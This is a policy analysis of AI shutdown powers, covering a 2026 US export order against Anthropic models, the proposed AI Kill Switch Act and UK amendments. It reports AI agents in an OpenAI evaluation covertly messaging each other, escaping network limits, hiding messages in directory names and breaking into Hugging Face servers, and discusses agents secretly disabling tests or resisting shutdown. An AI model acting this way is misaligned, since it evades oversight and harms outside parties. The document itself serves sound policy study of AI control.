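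According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reported at the end of June that researchers from the same centre had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards can still leave an unacceptable risk, but together they make the unpublished evaluation harder to take on trust.

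Congress learned of the order after it had taken effect. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had and whether other models could do the same things. They also asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process.

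The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada who could no longer use the models. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority, and described the harm to its business as "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. It had good reason to stay out of court, because it was negotiating with the same officials who would decide when its models could return.

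Legion dropped the case after access returned, as one of its lawyers discussed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export, so the department could make that claim again.

### How the order ended

The licence requirement applied "until further notice", and only another letter from the department could change it. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. The treasury department, the NSA and the national cyber director's office all joined the technical talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), so more agencies seem to have worked on ending the order than on issuing it.

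On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government could vet a short list of users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

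Fable 5 took a few days longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique Amazon had found. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, along with substantial computing power for testing and research. It had worked with federal testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered much of this anyway. But it announced these commitments on the day the government lifted the controls, and when Lutnick partly relaxed the controls earlier, he cited the company's promise to cooperate on future releases.

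Trump's executive order of 2 June made it voluntary for developers to share models with the government before release. After the controls imposed that month, however, developers may not regard the process as entirely voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire.

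The department could have asked for a fix by a set date, or restricted only the dangerous functions, before cutting off every foreign user. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argued that the government lacks a standard way to evaluate such problems and lacks remedies in proportion to them. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The export rules Lutnick used require no outside assessment. Congress could require one, and set a deadline for the government to justify its order, in a law written for AI, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

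## The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an August op-ed, Lieu also cited the June order against Anthropic, for which he said Washington had used "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies".

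The bill would give the secretary of homeland security a standby power to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain kinds of incident, without anyone having to declare an emergency first. Lieu's office has posted a text dated 13 July, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

### Which companies and systems it covers

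A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing in the United States. The market price applies even if the developer paid less, so a company with its own data centres gets no advantage. But as cloud prices fall, a later model that is just as capable could drop below the $100 million threshold.

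To be a "covered entity", a company must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, offer that technology to others (for example, through a hosted service), and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* says the revenue test would probably limit the bill mostly to major AI developers and system builders. A software company that builds its products on someone else's model could also qualify if it earned enough from them.

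The revenue test is ambiguous because the $500 million must come from "such technology". If that means one particular model, a new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If the phrase means large models in general, a company with enough sales would be covered from the first day of every release. The second reading makes much more sense, since the first would exempt the newest systems.

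The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that deals with cyberattacks, would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the systems' capabilities and their importance to national security. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that this gives CISA far too much discretion. Unlike British ministers under the Civil Contingencies Act, CISA could change these definitions without asking the legislature. But fixed thresholds would go out of date quickly, and the article itself calls revenue and computing power poor measures of danger.

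### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, meaning stop running the model to answer users
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary thinks may lead to a covered incident, break the law or violate the terms of service
- shut the system down.

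A company that runs its own models can usually do most of this already, as Anthropic did within hours in June. It is harder when the model is trying to avoid a shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. Semafor adds that models might copy themselves across the internet or disable the switch. And if a company has published a model's weights, it cannot stop other people from running their own copies. The bill addresses this only by requiring CISA to consider how companies release weights when it revises the definitions.

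The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown systems. CISA would have 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, and these could come out three months after the mandatory rule.

Another possible problem is the secretary's power to name people as likely to violate a company's terms of service. The company would have to be able to suspend anyone named, but the bill is unclear on whether the company must suspend them. It also gives the user no notice or appeal.

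According to a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill would establish a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill's text is weaker, since it only requires CISA to "consider" whether companies must be able to take smaller steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

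### What would justify an order

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- **Sabotage of a shutdown.** Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The culprit could apparently be a person as well as the AI.
- **Serious harm.** The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
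- **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws) or "other structured testing".

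Only the second kind requires harm. A coding agent that secretly disabled a failing test to finish a job might count as both concealment and loss of control. A shutdown would be disproportionate, but the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. CISA could receive many reports of minor misbehaviour.

In one respect, the trigger is narrower than some of the bill's supporters expect. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase appears in the text only where CISA considers which smaller steps companies should be able to take. Under the British Act, by contrast, ministers can make regulations when an emergency is about to occur.

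Lieu's office also claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the June order, but that order was about a jailbreak. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or pursued its own goal, and no one reported deaths or large losses, so the secretary could not have used this bill against it. This limit on government power may be sensible, but H.R. 9917 would leave the export rules in place, so officials who wanted to act on a risk could use them again.

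### After the order

The secretary would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither would have to agree. This consultation would still be an improvement on the process in June, when the Commerce Department did not put its letter through interagency review. The bill sets no standard of proof for deciding that an incident has occurred.

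As soon as practicable, a company that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), tell operators and users, as far as it could, how the order might affect them, and confirm to the secretary that it had obeyed. CISA would then have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for example by ignoring an order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks' income from its AI systems, but a much larger company might be able to afford the fines for a while. The secretary could impose a fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In a more urgent case, the attorney general could go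 to a district court, which could presumably order the company to comply.

An exception for technical defects could weaken these penalties. A defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty log file, but a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that it had the same 30 days to repair it.

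The company would have 48 hours after the order to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order. The text does not require the company to wait for the secretary's answer first, and appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it.

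This is much clearer than the licence process Anthropic faced in June. But the new right of appeal belongs only to the company, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, the software firm that sued over the June order, would have no stated right to use it.

### What the text leaves out

An order would have no expiry date and would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. American national emergencies at least need a yearly renewal notice, and British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days.

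The 48-hour limit makes this worse. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to get the June controls lifted. Under H.R. 9917, a company that took that long to fix its model would have missed its only chance to petition the secretary. It could still go to court until the 60 days ran out, but judges would review whether the original order was lawful, not whether it was still needed. An automatic expiry after 30 days, with a fresh determination required for any renewal, would solve most of this without delaying the first order.

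The secretary must report each order to Congress, with the determination behind it, the actions ordered and the name of the company. The bill sets no deadline for the report, so a secretary could send it months after a shutdown ended. The bill also exempts nonpublic information that companies provide from freedom of information requests. Users might therefore learn that an order existed but not why the secretary issued it.

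It is also doubtful that the bill covers models still in training. "Shut down such technology" could include stopping a training run, and one of the smaller steps CISA must consider is changing how much compute a system gets. But most of the required abilities concern inference and users, and the bill defines covered technology as a system already "developed" with a certain amount of computing power. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model and sold nothing would not be a covered entity. If a company sold some models and kept others for its own use, it would be arguable whether the bill covered the private ones. This matters because of what happened at OpenAI in July.

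### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face attack

The attack came from an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the tests without the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work. The agents were supposed to have internet access only through a service that let them install software packages.

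OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running this model used the package service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They started looking for ExploitGym answers on other companies' systems, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part. They reproduced one exploit and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

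The research model was probably a covered technology. OpenAI's account doesn't include computing costs, but the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the computing for each very likely cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

Whether OpenAI was a covered entity depends on whether the tests apply to each model separately or to the company's large models as a group. If they apply separately, OpenAI was not a covered entity for the research model, which did most of the damage but had no customers or revenue. If they apply to the group, OpenAI qualifies because its AI products easily earn $500 million a year, and the research model is another of its covered technologies. GPT-5.6 Sol at least passes the test of being available to others.

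**Did it happen outside structured testing?** The CyberScoop article concludes that the bill's exclusion for testing rules out "the exact scenarios" that prompted the bill. A government lawyer could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test, and that red-teaming under the bill requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI's lawyers would point to the words "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and argue that the agents were running evaluation tasks throughout.

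The government would have the better argument about the exclusion's purpose. The exclusion is presumably meant to let companies provoke dangerous behaviour safely without having to report it, and it makes little sense once that behaviour harms an outsider. But the wording is ambiguous enough that a company facing an order would have good reason to sue.

The Act might cover the earlier events more easily than the attack. Agents left their first message on the package service on 12 May and got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, while OpenAI was training new research models, and training is not obviously a form of testing. But the definition of covered technology is least clear for a model still in training.

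Loss of control is the category that best fits the incident. OpenAI itself described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Many agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, which was to solve ExploitGym, and only their methods were unintended. But others stopped working on their own tasks to help what some of them called the "swarm". The other categories are harder to establish. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports any deaths or $100 million in losses, or describes an agent sabotaging a shutdown instruction. The agents did encode messages in directory names, but that would count as concealment only if it hid their activity from a monitor.

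**When would OpenAI have had to report it?** The 15 days start when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, and OpenAI learned about this one in stages. In late May, one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 20 July, investigators connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The report would have been due on 12 July if the 15 days started with the June alert, and on 4 August if they started on 20 July. By 12 July, the agents were already spreading across Hugging Face's systems.

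Even the earlier deadline would have been too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI began halting the evaluation on 19 July and told the public two days later, so an order would probably have come after the danger had passed. It could still have helped the investigation. OpenAI chose to quarantine the research model and bring in outside experts, but an order would have required it to preserve the evidence and would have sent in government inspectors.

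The failure in July was mostly one of detection and judgment, since OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation at any time. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts OpenAI staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI calculates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. H.R. 9917 would not require any company to have such a monitor.

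### Supporters and critics

The bill's supporters mostly argue that a procedure should be in place before a crisis. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, also expects a business benefit, because customers will trust AI agents with more important work if someone can reliably stop them. ControlAI, a group worried about human extinction, backs the bill as a first step.

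Lieu's press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The poll probably measures support for the general idea better than opinion on the bill itself, since few voters would have a view on who should review an order or when it should end.

Critics most often compare the kill switch to a backdoor. The CyberScoop article cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit the access system. The article warns that attackers would look for the kill switch too, and that using it could stop AI agents in banks, power grids and water systems.

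The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. The chip gave the government a way to read private messages, while H.R. 9917 would leave the switch with the company, which usually has one already. The worry about infrastructure is stronger, because if thousands of organisations depend on one model, a wrongful shutdown could do serious damage whether a hacker or the secretary caused it. The bill could require backup systems for essential services, but as written it would only have CISA consider them.

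The same article argues that foreign governments will not want American AI if Washington can turn it off. The June order had already given them reason to worry. In July Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A law called the AI Kill Switch Act would make that harder. But its rules on notice, proportionality and appeal might reassure foreign customers more than another unexplained export letter.

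Other critics doubt that a switch deals with the real problem. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists accused the sponsors of making policy from science fiction and called for rigorous testing and more secure, resilient systems. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring. He told NBC that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

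The July attack counts against the first half of Gates's claim, because agents did take control of other companies' computers without being told to. The second half held up, since OpenAI was able to stop them. The attack is also good evidence for his preference for monitoring, because a shutdown power is of little use if the people who hold it don't know they need it. But monitoring alone would not let the government act if a company ignored the warning, so Congress could require both monitoring and a shutdown power.

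### Trump's remarks and the bill's progress

Both sides could quote Donald Trump. In April, before the bill existed, Fox Business asked him whether the government should have safeguards on AI such as a kill switch. "There should be," he answered, according to Chiacu and Heavey (2026), in *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*. In September, Axios quoted him as saying there would always be something to stop a robot: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Within days of that report, he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

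These remarks are compatible if Trump wants an off switch he controls but no new law about it. He did not commit in any of them to signing or vetoing H.R. 9917. Before the midterms, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

Congress has not moved quickly either. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it to pass in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins, but that looks unlikely with less than a month left and no committee vote reported.

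If the bill lapses on 3 January 2027, Lieu can reintroduce it in a much better position. Democrats will control both chambers, and House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He could also fix the drafting before a committee votes on it. CISA could extend the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but the bill doesn't let the agency change what counts as an incident, so only Congress can decide whether it covers an attack that begins in a test.

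## Proposals to halt AI training or take control of computing power

H.R. 9917 deals mostly with AI models that people already use. A government might instead want to stop a company from training a new model, or to take over the chips and data centres used for training. These measures affect different people, though public debate tends to treat them all as one "kill switch". Switching off a deployed model cuts off everyone who relies on it. Stopping a training run delays a model that usually has no customers yet. Taking possession of a data centre deprives the owner of it and gives officials computing power they could use themselves.

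### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the country's cyber-security rules to more industries. In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a power to shut down data centres and AI systems. He worked on the amendment with ControlAI (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*), a campaign group that also supports H.R. 9917. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the amendment.

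*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed that Parliament let ministers write regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order a shutdown. The powers could not have been used until ministers wrote the regulations, and ministers who disliked the idea could have chosen not to write them.

To order a shutdown, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

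- There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system.
- An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

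Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the switch would cover both AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The wording supports only the claim about cyber-attacks. It requires that a compromise already exist and that the AI system be available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, which a model in training normally isn't. Training a dangerous model would therefore not normally trigger the power, but once a released system had done so, a minister could close a whole data centre and so stop any training there.

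Superintelligence comes up only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. ControlAI says this could be the first legal definition of the term, but the clause only mentions it in a list of subjects for those reports.

The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. This is stricter than what the government has promised for the bill's existing powers to give companies national security directions. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* quotes a letter in which ministers said they would lay copies of directions before Parliament by default, except where national security made this impossible. Sobel's clause had no such exception. But it did not require a vote or set an expiry date, whereas regulations under the Civil Contingencies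 Act lapse within days unless both Houses approve them.

Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. H.R. 9917 requires no such exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The High Court could cancel or change a minister's requirements and order compensation. But the clause lets operators seek these remedies only when officials use its enforcement powers, such as closing premises, against someone they suspect of breaking the regulations. A company that obeyed the original order would apparently have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions, and so might have a weaker remedy than a company that resisted.

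Sobel argued that Britain has no "big red button" at present, and it does lack a purpose-built switch. But the Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers ban activities and requisition property in an emergency, so they could probably close a data centre if the danger was serious enough, though they would have no equipment or practice for doing it.

### What happened to it

The Commons debated Sobel's clause on 16 June alongside many other amendments, according to the copy of Hansard in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three votes that day, including one in which MPs rejected a proposed strategy on digital sovereignty by 255 to 77. Sobel's clause was not added to the bill.

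Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried again in the House of Lords. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also imposes duties on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and people who break the rules could go to prison for up to two years. It covers any AI system "operating from data centres", even one the public cannot use. It could therefore cover a model that a company kept for itself, but only after the model had compromised a network.

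Clement-Jones also renumbered the subsections without updating all the references between them. As printed, the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises. A judge could probably work out what he meant, but drafting a power in advance is supposed to let people catch this kind of mistake before anyone needs it.

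ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Clement-Jones calling the powers a "vital safety net". The government disagreed, and in September a Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Without government support, the clause had little chance of becoming law.

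Ministers did want some new powers over AI. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were considering ways to restrict access to systems that seriously threatened national security. In October they tabled their own clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes it as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that do not comply. Inspections might reveal a dangerous model but would not stop it. The bill was due for a major vote on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

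Another British proposal, described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, would ban the development of superintelligent AI. The ban would cover the training that Sobel's clause mostly missed, though officials would still have to detect it.

### What American law could do

Congress has passed no law for stopping an AI training run. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, surveyed the laws a president might use instead. It concluded that these laws could not support a full system for licensing AI development, though several could contribute to one. It ranked the Defense Production Act of 1950 first.

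Most of that Act is temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran to the end of September 2025, so a compulsory order to an AI company today would be valid only if a later extension by Congress were in force.

A few sections, including section 708, are permanent and do not depend on the renewals. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence if they are sued under competition law. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. This is the mildest way to halt training, but a company that refused to join could carry on training while its competitors waited.

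The compulsory powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act let a president make a company fill a government contract before its other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials who wanted computing power in a crisis could use the first power to get cloud services ahead of other customers.

Using Title I to stop a training run would stretch the Act further. According to LawAI, the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order the other companies to prioritize different work. In its memorandum, LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and considers it unlikely. FEMA relied on the allocation power in an April 2020 order to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country, which LawAI overlooks when it says presidents have not used the power since the Cold War.

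The 2020 order weakens the objection that the Act is about production and cannot be used to restrict anything. But FEMA restricted exports because American hospitals needed the masks, and a president who halted a training run because the model was dangerous would not be securing a supply. Since the memorandum appeared, the Supreme Court has also refused to find a power to impose tariffs in the word "regulate", and it might be just as unwilling to find a power to ban AI training in the word "allocate".

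The Act has been more useful for gathering information. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI used it to make developers report their largest training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department had begun collecting reports by late January 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the government lost what would have been its best legal means of learning about a training run before deciding whether to stop it.

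The Act also no longer lets a president take possession of property. Title II originally allowed the government to requisition equipment, materials and facilities if the need was immediate and could not be met any other way, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who seized a data centre without statutory authority would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills.

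Some narrower seizure laws are still in force. A 1948 law on military conscription lets a president order goods for the armed forces from a factory and take possession of it if the owner refuses. The law covers "articles or materials", so it applies much more clearly to a chip factory than to a company that trains models on chips it already has.

IEEPA is poorly suited to use against an American company training a model in the United States, because it requires both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Foreign investors might supply the interest, but the threat would still be domestic. The law works better against foreigners who rent American chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on it to propose a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models.

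### Who pays

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Two cases from the Second World War show that the amount the government would have to pay for control over compute depends heavily on whether officials take it over or just order its owners to stop using it.

In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it for more than three years. The owners had no other plant and lost their customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for the temporary loss of the business's value as a going concern, as well as rent for the building and machines. If the government occupied a data centre, its owner could make a similar claim. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rent alone for 100,000 chips would be about $144 million a month.

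Also in 1942, the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to more useful work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed them nothing, because it had only stopped them from working the mines temporarily during a war and had not occupied or used the mines itself.

An order to stop a training run resembles the order that closed the gold mines. The company would keep its chips and could use them for something else. It could still argue that a long halt had destroyed most of their value, since chips become outdated within a few years, but it would find compensation much harder to win than the laundry did. Officials would have a financial reason to order a halt rather than take possession of the chips. A president could not make up for the lack of a statute by offering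 to pay, because compensation doesn't make an unauthorised seizure lawful.

### What a halt would require in practice

A legal power to halt AI training is of little use if officials do not know who is training which systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the capabilities governments would need for a halt. The institute wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, but governments could build the capabilities for a halt without deciding in advance to use them.

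A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a government trying to locate the chips could start with the companies' sales records. Those records become less reliable once owners resell the chips or smugglers move them, as smugglers have done with restricted Nvidia chips sent to China.

Manufacturers could build a location check into new chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check can show that a chip sold to a company in Ohio has not gone to Asia. It cannot identify the building, and older chips may not support it, so inspectors would still have to visit data centres.

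A large training run uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide from the power company. Biden's order required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations. The size of a run is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each one does per second and by the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a company would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach the threshold. They would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes.

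Smaller runs are much harder to spot. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues proposed banning runs above 10²⁴ operations. About 290 H100s could reach that limit in 100 days, and they would fit in an ordinary server room. The proposal therefore also requires owners to register and accept monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the limit.

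The limit would probably have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under supervision.

**Separating training from inference.** A government might want to stop the training of new models while keeping existing ones available. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a copy of a finished model can often answer users on a few chips with little outside communication. Officials could limit the connections between small groups of chips, which would slow training far more than inference. Inspectors could require companies to keep records of their computations, then rerun random samples to check the records.

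The distinction between training a model and running it, called inference, is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers train it on the attempts that succeed, so much of the computing goes into running the model. From outside, this can look like serving customers. Researchers have also found ways to train models across distant sites with much less communication between them. A halt that spared inference would therefore need inspectors who could see what the chips were computing, and companies would worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets.

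Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead an agreement under which governments would check each other's compliance. These governments would have considerable control over new chips, because the most advanced factories depend on equipment from a few countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. They would have much less control over chips already in use. Negotiating the agreement and registering existing chips would take far longer than signing an order, so governments would have to do most of this work before any emergency.

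### The main objections

The suspicion that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic shows how a government might misuse powers over compute. A power to halt training would let officials delay one company while its rivals caught up. Taking possession of compute would be even more dangerous, because the government could run powerful models without the owner's employees there to object.

Supporters usually point to safeguards, such as the report to Parliament and the appeal to the High Court in Sobel's clause. These would help after a bad decision, but a seven-day reporting deadline would not prevent one. A precise definition of when the power can be used would do more to prevent bad decisions, as would a rule that let officials shut down a data centre but not run it.

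The British government's main objection is that dangerous work would continue abroad. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, had supported Sobel's amendment, arguing in a post quoted by TechRound, a news site for startups, that the UK "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot stop threats on its own soil. Miotti is right about threats such as an AI system attacking hospitals from a London data centre, because shutting it down would help whatever companies do in California. The government's objection applies to superintelligence, which a British shutdown would do little to prevent because, as Smith says, Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models.

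The United States hosts far more AI computing power than any other country, so a halt there would matter much more than one elsewhere. It would also give companies a stronger reason to move abroad and give foreign competitors time to catch up. Proponents of an international agreement accept that a halt by the United States alone would have these drawbacks, which is largely why they want an agreement.

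Regulation can also reduce access to useful models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. This finding concerns regulation in general and is weak evidence about the effects of a switch that ministers might never use. But a company deciding where to build a data centre would probably consider both.

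Harm to other users is a more immediate problem, especially if ministers close a whole building. During the June debate in Westminster Brief, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 percent of Britain's public cloud market. The health service and the tax authority have long contracts with large cloud companies. If ministers closed the wrong data centre to stop an AI system from disrupting essential services, they could disrupt those services just as badly.

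Sobel's clause partly allows for this, since a minister could shut down an AI system and leave the data centre running. He also pointed out that some data centres specialise in AI. But the clause does not require ministers to try shutting down the AI system first. It should, and it should also require them to identify the hospitals and other essential services that use a data centre before they close it.

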